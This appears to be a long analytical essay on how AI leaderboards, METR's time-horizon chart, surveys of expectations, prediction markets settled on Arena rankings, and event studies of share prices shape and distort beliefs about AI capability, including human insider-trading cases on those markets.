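Over the next quarter, the tenth-placed funds took in 31% more new money than the eleventh-placed ones. Kaniel and Parham estimate that this gap was about seven times the extra money that better performance normally attracts. There was no similar gap between any other neighbouring ranks.

The list contained no new information, since anyone could have worked out the ranking from public returns. In other months the newspaper printed similar lists in its back pages, but appearing on one of those had no effect on how much money a fund took in. Investors were apparently responding to the list's prominence. Other funds run by the same company also took in more money, especially at smaller companies.

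To get on the list, managers whose funds were close to tenth place at the start of the last month began to make bets that set them apart from similar funds. These bets raised their chance of success but also their risk of doing badly. Labs that test many variants of a model on Arena and publish the best have a similar incentive, although a failed attempt does them much less harm.

College rankings show how much presentation matters. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, studied the rankings published by the magazine U.S. News & World Report. When the magazine printed explicit ranks, moving up one place raised applications to a college by about 1%. When it listed colleges alphabetically, the underlying ranking had no effect on applications. Readers still had data on quality and an explanation of how to calculate the ranks, but it seems few applicants did so.

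Other researchers have found that certain cut-offs matter more than the exact place. Daniel Hickman and his co-authors estimated that applications fell by 2% to 6% when a college dropped out of the U.S. News top 50, with no matching fall in its quality. The first page of the printed guide ended at 50th place. According to a summary by the American Educational Research Association, Reback and Alter found that colleges in the top 25 received 6% to 10% more applications, but that a college's exact rank didn't predict how many it got. This is hard to reconcile with the steady gain from each place that Luca and Smith found. If AI rankings work the way Reback and Alter describe, a lab would gain little from moving from fifth to fourth but a lot from entering the group that reporters name.

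Professional investors are also influenced by what catches their attention. Da and Huynh (2025), in *Attention Allocation and Fund Flows*, studied institutional investors, such as pension funds, on a platform whose screen display made some funds easier to notice almost at random. The extra attention brought those funds more money, which pushed up the prices of the shares they held.

These studies make it plausible that ranking first brings a lab more attention than its score alone would, but we can't use them to estimate how much. The comparison with AI is also weak.

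The first difference is that a new AI ranking often contains results from tests that nobody else has run, so investors who respond to it may be learning something new. Investors could have calculated everything in the Wall Street Journal's list themselves, so any reaction to it was a reaction to publicity.

Second, a reader of the newspaper could put money directly into the fund on the list, and a mutual fund's price depends on the value of its holdings, not on the fund's popularity. Someone impressed by Gemini has to buy shares in all of Alphabet, including its advertising business. If enthusiasm for Gemini pushes Alphabet's share price too high, other investors can profit by selling.

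The third difference is that first place is less scarce in AI. The newspaper printed one prominent list per category each quarter, but AI has many leaderboards, which disagree with each other and can change within days. An investor who sees three labs claim first place in the same month may start to ignore all such claims.

A version of the mutual fund study might still be possible for AI. Arena sometimes gives two models with the same score different places, as it did with Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder in November. If researchers collected many pairs like this, they could check whether the higher-placed model got more press coverage or more new customers. They would need to account for Google getting more attention than most labs whatever its rank.

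### METR's time-horizon chart

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the most widely shared charts of AI progress. The chart plots the length of the tasks that each new model can complete, which has grown exponentially for years, and doesn't rank the models. It is easier to understand than an index score because everyone knows what an hour of work is.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation produces each point:

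1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. For some tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

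The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls. Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours and k is 1. It would succeed on half of 40-hour tasks, but to get an 80% success rate you would have to give it tasks of 10 hours or less. For 98% the limit would be about 49 minutes. METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure reliability that high, so the last figure only illustrates how quickly a horizon shrinks when failure is expensive.

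A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, based on how long they take people. Many people misread it as the time an AI can work on its own, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

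The human times also come from people new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who knows the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work, much of which also involves other people and has no clear test of success.

The most common overreach is to apply the chart to all kinds of work. When the chart first spread on social media in 2025, Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that posts were applying a result about software to tasks in general, which METR's researchers had not done. METR later found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR as warning that "people are reading too much into the graph".

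Even for software, the individual points are very uncertain. In notes on the chart's limitations, one of its main authors at METR (2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate more than doubled, but most of the first interval lies inside the second. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because models tend to fail the same tasks. The intervals had grown because the best models were solving most of the tasks, leaving few long ones to test them on. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

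METR's author has more confidence in the trend than in any single point. He thinks the original paper's important result was that horizons had doubled every six to seven months over the long run. An independent check supports this trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more. This makes sense because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. A bias that affected only the long tasks could change the trend, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had introduced such a bias by giving the harder tasks to stronger people.

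Even when the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the doublings can represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

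### The chart's November update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presented new METR results on AI's ability to help with AI research. The update added much longer tasks, as well as tasks that require judgment and have no answer a computer can check.

Two days later a technology site ran the headline *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, followed by a warning that AI "still fails the judgment test" (Faisal, 2026). The article kept the most important limitation, which many posts about the original chart had left out, but neither its headline nor its opening gives a success rate. On METR's usual definition, a one-week horizon means that the model fails about half of week-long tasks. A manager who read that AI could "finish" a week's work would probably expect a higher success rate.

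The growth rate also changed in the retelling. Faisal wrote that the original chart showed task length doubling roughly every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gave the same figure. The original paper gave a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. Four months is closer to the recent pace. METR's author noted in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. Extrapolated over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 64.

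Results on the judgment tasks were less impressive. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

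OpenAI has found a similar gap in internal use, where its models do worse on the tasks employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

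Naam's title is stronger than this evidence supports. He estimated the horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index, so part of the gap could come from that conversion. METR had also said from the start that its tasks are cleaner than real work. The comparison is a good reason not to use the chart to forecast what a company can hand over to AI next year, but it is a weaker objection to METR's claim that AI is improving exponentially at the kind of task METR tests.

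### Judging AI as if it were a person

People assume that a result about software applies to all work partly because the same inference usually works for humans. Someone who can solve a hard maths problem can almost certainly solve an easy one, and we would expect an expert programmer to be able to find a button on a screen. AI's abilities are uneven in ways that people's are not. A METR author estimated in January that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, although it could do software tasks that take a person far longer.

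A model might answer 80% of hard questions correctly and also 80% of easy ones. A person who did that well on the hard questions would get nearly all the easy ones right. People who assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI will therefore expect too much of the model on simple tasks after seeing its score on a hard exam, and too little of it on hard tasks after watching it fail a simple one.

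Leaderboards make their readers more prone to the first mistake, because test-makers keep replacing easy questions with harder ones. Everyday use can lead people to make either mistake, depending on what they ask.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a right or wrong answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks from two standard benchmarks. People's inferences followed consistent patterns that a computer model could learn to predict. The researchers call these patterns the human generalisation function.

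They then asked how well language models would do if people used them only where they expected them to succeed. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model is worth using only where it will be right more than 90% of the time, and people have to guess where that is. When mistakes were very harmful, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose for it, because people misjudged where it would succeed and fail. A model with a higher benchmark score can therefore give worse results in use, at least until people learn where it fails.

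The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found the same habit in laboratory experiments. When an AI failed a question that people find easy, subjects took this as strong evidence that it would do badly overall, and they took success on a hard question as strong evidence that it would do well. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, unhelpful answers reduced trust more when they were less like the answer a person would expect, even if they were no less helpful than answers closer to it.

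The models in Vafa and colleagues' study are more than two years old, and current ones make far fewer simple mistakes. Judging AI by human standards may therefore mislead people less often on everyday questions, but it could still mislead them about whole jobs. In METR's November results, models that can do a week of programming were worse than people at scoring arguments, which few would have guessed from the programming alone.

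Investors risk inferring too much about a model's market from its benchmark score. A company that sells coding tools may deserve a higher valuation when a model it uses takes first place on a coding benchmark. But that score is weak evidence that the same model will soon replace accountants or call-centre staff.

### What people expect AI to do

A survey published in October 2026 shows how much estimates of AI capability can differ. In August, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives some further figures.

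| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own work time that AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
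| US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model, so they depend partly on that model. Even the public's 5.4% is about twice the usual US economic growth rate. The staff are also an unusual group, because they chose to work at an AI lab, they gain if it succeeds, and some of them use models that nobody outside has seen.

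Staff and the public had similar views of what AI can already do. They mostly disagreed about the future and about how much time AI saves. This gap is unlikely to come from staff knowing the latest test scores, since better information about current models should also lead them to disagree with the public about what AI can do now. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. The researchers attribute the gap to different experiences of AI rather than different theories of the economy.

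It isn't clear how many people look at leaderboards. Many have used a chatbot, and the survey fits the idea that people judge today's AI mainly from experience. If so, a new top-ranked model will change public opinion slowly, as people use it or hear from others who have. Their experience may also lag behind the frontier, because free products may use a smaller model, or a setting that does less reasoning, than the one at the top of the leaderboard. The effort setting alone can change a model's benchmark score greatly, so two people could use the same model and form quite different ideas of what AI can do.

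Experience seems to matter less for beliefs about the pace of progress. The technology news site The Decoder reported that in another Anthropic survey, this one of Claude users, expectations about pace were "strikingly consistent" across groups regardless of experience. Those respondents had all chosen the same product, so they may have been more alike than the public is. But if heavy and light users expect the same pace, their expectations probably don't come from their own use. News coverage and charts like METR's are obvious candidates, and researchers could test this by asking people which rankings and charts they had seen.

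Forecasters also use METR's chart as a common measure. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey in which three groups predicted when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events), and 2037 among the public.

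The groups agreed much more closely about the near future. The longest 80% horizon at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, or about six months at a doubling every four months, but the public's median answers put the two about ten years apart. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other, because the median respondent may differ from one question to the next. Still, the public seems to expect progress to slow sharply soon after 2026, and the experts seem to expect a smaller slowdown.

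The specialists were more cautious about distant milestones, such as when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. So the experts in this survey could expect AI to manage a day's programming by 2030 and still think that most office work would be safe long after that.

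People who follow the measurements closely have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra, who had since joined METR, called these forecasts "much too conservative". In November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was roughly 40 hours on METR's longer set of tasks.

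## Betting markets that pay out on leaderboard rank

Users of the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi trade monthly contracts on which AI model is "best". Both sites settle these contracts by checking Arena's text leaderboard at a fixed time. A company's share price can respond to anything about a model launch, but these contracts pay out on rank alone, so a new model can move their price only by changing what traders expect the leaderboard to show.

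### What a contract pays for

A contract pays $1 if the named outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't, so traders read its price as a probability. On 24 November 2026, a Polymarket contract on Google having the best model at the end of the month stood at about 97 cents, and one on Anthropic at about 1.5 cents, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). Someone who pays 97 cents gains 3 cents if Google wins and loses 97 if it doesn't, so they can expect to profit only if Google's chance is above 97%. Anyone who thinks the chance is lower can take the other side.

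The displayed probability differs slightly from the prices at which people can trade. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a bet on the company's worth when its shares start trading, the site shows a 65.5% chance of $1.50 to $1.75 trillion. Betting on that range costs 68.3 cents, and betting against it costs 37.3 cents, which is equivalent to selling at 62.7 cents. The displayed 65.5% is the midpoint between the buying price of 68.3 cents and the selling price of 62.7 cents.

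The two sites define the "best" model differently. The table combines DeFi Rate's summary of the December rules with *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's contract terms.

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| What traders bet on | A company | One named model |
| Time of the check (New York) | Noon | 10 a.m. |
| First criterion | Arena's Rank column | Best place the model could hold, given the error margins |
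| If models tie | Higher Arena score, before rounding | Higher Arena score |
| If they still tie | Alphabetical order of companies | More votes, then earlier release |

Kalshi first compares models by the upper end of their rank spread on Arena, so closely matched models can tie for first. The tie-break then picks the model with the highest score, which is always among those tied. A one-point lead therefore wins the bet, even if the margin of error is ten points. Another Kalshi contract, *TOPAI*, pays only if a company's model holds first place without a tie on at least one day before a deadline, which is much harder when the top scores are close.

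The payout can also depend more on the settlement date than on the models. Polymarket's September market settled a day before Gemini 4 Argon passed Claude Opus 5.5 on the leaderboard, so the Anthropic contract paid $1 and the Google contract paid nothing.

A bet on a named model can lose even if another model from the same company finishes first. In October, Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models on Kalshi's list finished first, so everyone who still held a "yes" contract there lost. The same thing happened in July and September. DeFi Rate points out that the prices of Kalshi's Claude contracts therefore don't add up to Anthropic's chance of winning.

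### How style control can change the winner

Arena's default table adjusts for length and formatting (style control), but both sites use the table without this adjustment. If IT之家 took its weekly figures from the default table, the November scores show how much the adjustment matters.

| Model | Default table, 16–22 November | Style control removed, 24 November | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1539 | +12 |
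| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 1528 | +8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | 1523 | +10 |

Carbon wins either way, and removing the adjustment widens its lead over Argon from 7 points to 11. A week earlier, IT之家 reported Carbon only four points ahead, at 1526 to 1522. If removing the adjustment had then added 12 points to Argon and 8 to Carbon, instead of the reverse, both would have had 1534, and the digits after the decimal point would have decided the bet. If Carbon had led by only two points, the same change would have made Argon the outright winner with the same votes and models.

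This may have happened in August. Kalshi paid out on Claude Opus 5 at the end of the month, but at the start of September Arena's usual table had Claude Fable 5 in first place by two points. Style control could explain the difference, but so could new votes in the days between. Anthropic makes both models, so Polymarket's company contract would have paid the same people whichever model ranked first.

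Polymarket has also offered bets on the default table. In November 2025 it ran a contract called *Which company has top AI model end of November?*, with "Style Control On" in brackets, alongside its usual contract on the "best" model. Traders had to read the rules to learn the difference between "top" and "best".

### What the odds measure

The price of these contracts is a forecast of what Arena's table will show at a particular time. A trader may believe that one company has the more capable model and still be right to bet on another.

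In the week to 22 November, IT之家 listed Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 with the same Arena score, 1503. Opus 4.6 had won Kalshi's contract in February, and a version of it won every month until June. Fable 5.2 came out in November and led the Intelligence Index, but Arena's voters rated the older model about as highly, so a trader who had bet on capability would have lost.

News stories often drop this distinction. In October the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reported that Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the month's best model, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. The story presented the odds as the market's judgement of each company's strength in AI development and didn't mention Arena. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had taken first place on Epoch's index just a month earlier. The low odds meant that traders didn't expect Arena voters to put an OpenAI model first by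 31 October.

In December 2025, the newsletter The Deep View ran the headline *Prediction markets: Google to win 2026 AI race*. Hiner (2025) told readers that Kalshi's market used Arena's leaderboard, but the headline equated a top ranking there with winning the AI race. Google won Polymarket's January contract and Anthropic won the next eight. Google's models were on top again in November, so the headline may still come true in the narrow sense that Google leads the leaderboard at the year-end check on 31 December.

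The odds are some evidence of capability, because better models tend to score higher on Arena. But they can't contain more information about capability than the leaderboard they predict, and they share its biases.

### How often the favourite wins

The pages that record past prices include prices for three favourites whose contracts have since settled. Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* showed Anthropic at 91 cents for the end of April 2026, Polymarket Explorer showed it at 89% for the end of June, and 商傳媒 listed Google at 70% on 13 October. All three won, but this is weak evidence that the prices were accurate. If the prices were exactly right and the results were independent, all three would win about 57% of the time.

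A more useful comparison is with a forecaster who knows nothing about AI and always bets on last month's winner. DeFi Rate lists Polymarket's winners from August 2025 to October 2026. Google won the first six months, Anthropic the next eight, and Google the last one. That strategy would have been right in 12 of 14 months, or 86%, so a market doesn't show much skill by picking the winner in most months. It would have to predict the changes in February and October. Google's 70% on 13 October doesn't show that the market predicted the second change, because Argon had already been first for almost two weeks.

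A proper test of this would need the price of every company's contract at fixed times before each check, such as a month, a week and a day. One could then count how often the favourite at each of those times went on to win, and see whether outcomes priced at 70% happened about 70% of the time.

Long-range bets are harder because companies keep releasing new models. In August, Kalshi's traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents to lead a different leaderboard, LiveBench's coding average, on 31 December. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) compared that price with the forecasts of an eight-member expert panel, whose median was 35% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was then about two points ahead of OpenAI's best model. The traders seem to have given more weight to this lead, while the panel gave more to what OpenAI might release in the remaining four months.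 The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company not on Kalshi's list would lead, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing.

### How much money is involved

Trading in the Arena contracts peaked in the winter of 2025–26 and has fallen sharply since. These are DeFi Rate's figures for some of the months:

| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
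| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | Gemini 3 Pro | $471,000 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.2 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million | Claude Opus 4.6 | $56,000 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | $3.3 million | Claude Opus 5 | $155,000 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | $4.2 million | None on the list | $254,000 |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | None on the list | $97,000 |

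The November contracts had drawn about $1.95 million across the two sites by the 24th. Single-day markets are smaller still. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?* drew $8,000 from 105 traders.

Even these figures overstate how much people were willing to stake on their opinions. According to Accrue, a site that lists such contracts, $2.7 million of Polymarket's $7.5 million in November 2025 was on the contract for the French company Mistral, which was never a serious contender. Google, which won, accounted for $833,000. Much of the volume on long shots probably comes from people collecting tiny, nearly certain gains. In a September 2025 market, for example, one user paid $571 for 572 "no" contracts, at 99.9 cents each, to make 57 cents. DeFi Rate's figures for Kalshi also overstate the money staked, because they count every contract at its full $1 value even if it sold for a few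 cents.

The stock market is far larger than these betting markets. Investors usually trade billions of dollars' worth of Alphabet shares alone in a day, more than the roughly $200 million that Polymarket's Arena contracts drew in the 15 months of DeFi Rate's record. A fund could not bet a meaningful amount on these sites without moving the price against itself. If Google's odds and Alphabet's shares rise on the same day, both probably reacted to the same launch. The bets are too small to move share prices directly, but the odds could still influence investors who read about them in the news.

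### Suspicions of insider trading

Someone who knows what a lab is about to do can easily profit in a small market. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information reported that four of the accounts together made over $13,000. The timing looked suspicious, but the bets could have been lucky guesses, and the report did not establish who owned the accounts.

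In early 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI didn't name the employee or disclose the trades, so there is no public link to the December bets.

The largest case involves a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo. On 27 May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced fraud and money-laundering charges against him (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on Google's yearly list of popular searches, not on AI models, and he could allegedly see the list before publication (Debevoise, *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading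 Charge*, 2026).

In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), again quoting Wired, reports that they argue the bets were ordinary gambling, which US commodities law doesn't cover. They also argue that the US has no authority over an Italian living in Zurich who used a non-US platform. If the court agrees, prosecutors would find it harder to bring a similar case over a bet on Arena, at least on Polymarket's main site.

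Arena contracts are open to the same kind of abuse. Labs see their scores early in Arena's private tests, which number more than 300 according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*. An employee who has seen a score well above the current leader's, and knows the launch date, has a large advantage over other traders. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, prediction markets have courted people with inside knowledge, arguing that their bets make prices more informative. That may be true, but other traders lose money to insiders and may stop trading once they suspect insiders are involved.

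The rules have tightened since December. Polymarket introduced stricter market integrity rules in March 2026, according to Beecher Local's *Soldier's insider trading case puts prediction markets to the test* (2026). The company says it referred a soldier who traded on classified information to the Justice Department. Kalshi also investigates trades, and Fortune (2026) reported that the YouTube star MrBeast's company fired a video editor after Kalshi flagged about $4,000 of unusually successful trades. By early April the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had issued guidance on prediction markets and begun the process of writing new rules, according to a publication list from the law firm Sidley (2026). Debevoise advises companies to extend their trading policies to confidential information about product launches and platform rankings, which would cover a lab's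 private Arena results.

### A reason to influence the votes

Anyone can vote on Arena, including people who have bet on its rankings in one of these markets. A contract that pays $1 if a model ranks first and nothing if it ranks second pays the same for a lead of one point as for a lead of fifty. When two models are nearly level, a trader could profit from a few dishonest votes.

Arena's main protection is blind voting, since only anonymous votes count towards the official ranking. This makes it hard to favour a model on purpose, though someone who can recognise its answers could still do so. Polymarket's December rules also exclude entries marked AutoEval, which Arena ranks using AI predictions of how people would vote.

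Kalshi's terms set an accountability level of $25,000 per model for each trader, and an exchange can ask a trader to explain a position that reaches this level. Kalshi can also review a result before paying out. But revisions that Arena makes after the contract expires don't count under the terms, and Kalshi normally pays by the next day. If Arena removed suspicious votes a week later and the ranking changed, the traders who had been paid would keep their money.

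The small amounts at stake limit this incentive. With less than $100,000 of trading on Kalshi in all of October, a manipulator could not have won much there. Labs have far more to gain from first place than most bettors do, since they can use it to attract customers and investors.

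## Share prices around model releases

Share prices are harder to interpret than betting odds, because the price of an Alphabet share depends on everything investors expect the company to earn. Researchers use event studies to try to isolate the effect of a single AI model.

### Calculating an abnormal return

On day t, a share's abnormal return is

AR_t = R_t − α − β × M_t,

where R_t is the share's return and M_t is the market's. The researcher estimates α and β from an earlier period. β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Adding up the abnormal returns over the days of the event window gives the cumulative abnormal return.

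Take an imaginary company with an α of 0.05% and a β of 1.2 that launches a model on day 0:

| Day | Share | Market | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0% | +0.5% | +0.65% | +1.35% |
| 1 | −1.0% | −1.0% | −1.15% | +0.15% |
| 2 | +0.6% | +1.0% | +1.25% | −0.65% |
| Total | +1.6% | +0.5% | +0.75% | +0.85% |

The share rose 1.6% over the three days, but nearly half of that rise was predictable from its past behaviour. It fell on day 1, but its abnormal return was slightly positive because a share like this usually falls further when the market drops 1%.

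If the share's abnormal returns normally vary by about 1.5% a day, their three-day total varies by about 2.6% (1.5% × √3), so chance could easily produce a total of 0.85%. Averaging over 29 launches would cut the variation to about 0.5%.

### Prices respond to surprise

Investors try to anticipate launches, so a launch moves the share price only when the result differs from what they expected. Suppose first place on a leaderboard would add 5% to a company's value, and investors think its new model has an 80% chance of getting it. They will already have bid the price up by 4% (80% of 5%) before the launch. The price then rises by about 1% if the model comes first and falls by about 4% if it doesn't.

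These moves average to zero over many launches, since 0.8 × 1% − 0.2 × 4% = 0. A researcher who averaged every launch would therefore find no effect, and looking only at launches that reached first place would give 1%, a fifth of the true value. To find the full 5%, the researcher would have to subtract the average move after failures from the average move after successes.

Betting odds could help, because they record what traders expected. Dividing the price move by the chance of failure gives the full effect of ranking first. If traders gave a company an 80% chance and its shares rose 1% when it succeeded, that implies a full effect of 1% / 0.2, or 5%. This works badly for strong favourites. In late November 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97% chance of finishing the month first. A researcher would have to divide by 0.03, so an ordinary 1.5% move in Alphabet's shares would look like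 a rank effect of 50%.

### Companies that rise when people use more AI

The most detailed evidence on releases covers thousands of US companies, most of which don't build AI models. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied which companies' shares rise when people use more AI. Their data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models, and cover 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026. That is only about 2% of current AI use worldwide, and OpenRouter's users are probably more technical than most.

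For each week, the researchers combined the growth in tokens, spending and users into a single number. They measured each company's AI exposure as how closely its share price had followed that number over the previous 13 weeks, after adjusting for movements in the overall market. Every week they sorted the companies by exposure into five groups of about 680 and calculated the return from buying the most exposed group and betting against the least exposed.

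Between March 2024 and March 2026, this strategy returned an average of 60.4 basis points a week, which would compound to about 37% a year before trading costs. Adjusting for company size, recent momentum and other known patterns in share returns lowered the weekly average to 52.6 basis points. Much of the return came from large companies. With every company weighted equally, the strategy earned 29.3 basis points a week, or 18.9 after the same adjustments, which is too little to rule out chance.

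A company can have high exposure in this sense without being an AI company. Technology firms had an average exposure close to zero, while retailers had the highest average. Among S&P 500 companies, the advertising software firm AppLovin ranked highest, and the chipmaker AMD was near the bottom.

Each company's exposure is estimated from only 13 weekly observations, so a good part of the estimate is probably noise. The two extreme groups also had the most volatile shares, as one would expect if many of their members were there by chance. Such noise would tend to shrink the gap between the groups, so it doesn't explain the 60.4 basis points, but it does make any one company's placement less reliable.

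Borri and colleagues then compared the most and least exposed groups around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and around 36 releases by other developers. The figures below show how much more the most exposed group gained on average than the least exposed, from the release day to five trading days later. The t-statistic in brackets is that difference divided by its standard error, and researchers usually look for a value of about 2 or more.

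| Adjustment | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| General market | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
| Five standard factors | 0.75% (1.39) | 0.24% (0.71) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

The 1.7% gain around frontier releases falls to 0.9% after the fullest adjustment, and the evidence for it is then fairly weak. Other releases had a smaller effect, but chance could explain the difference. The unadjusted difference is 0.75 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.65 if the two sets of releases are independent.

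The gain also came slowly, with only 0.7 of the 1.7 points coming on the release day and the day after. Leaderboard results often come out on the first day, so a quick reaction to them would have appeared mostly in those two days.

Bigger surprises should move share prices more, and some evidence suggests that they do. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found a gap of about 5% between exposed and unexposed companies after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They measured exposure by the tasks a company's workers do, so their figure isn't strictly comparable with Borri and colleagues'. Still, few investors had expected ChatGPT, while by 2025 they could expect a new frontier model every few weeks.

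### What happened in the other weeks

Borri and colleagues excluded every week with a frontier release, and the strategy still earned 34.3 basis points a week. This suggests that releases did not drive the returns of exposed companies.

By their calendar, roughly 27 of the 108 weeks had a frontier release, which implies an average return of about 1.4% in those weeks. That quarter of the weeks therefore produced somewhat more than half of the total. The rest came in weeks without a frontier release, when the return still averaged 33.1 basis points a week after the researchers also excluded weeks with other releases.

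The strategy's steady return accounts for part of the 1.7% around releases. At 34.3 basis points a week, the strategy would earn about 0.4% over six ordinary trading days. The adjusted figures are better here because they subtract each group's usual drift.

Shares in exposed companies may return more because they are riskier, or because investors gradually became more optimistic about the companies. Labs may also happen to release models while AI shares are rising. Shares in exposed companies had already started to outperform in the five days before frontier releases, which could reflect leaks and heavily advertised launches, or a general rise unrelated to the coming model.

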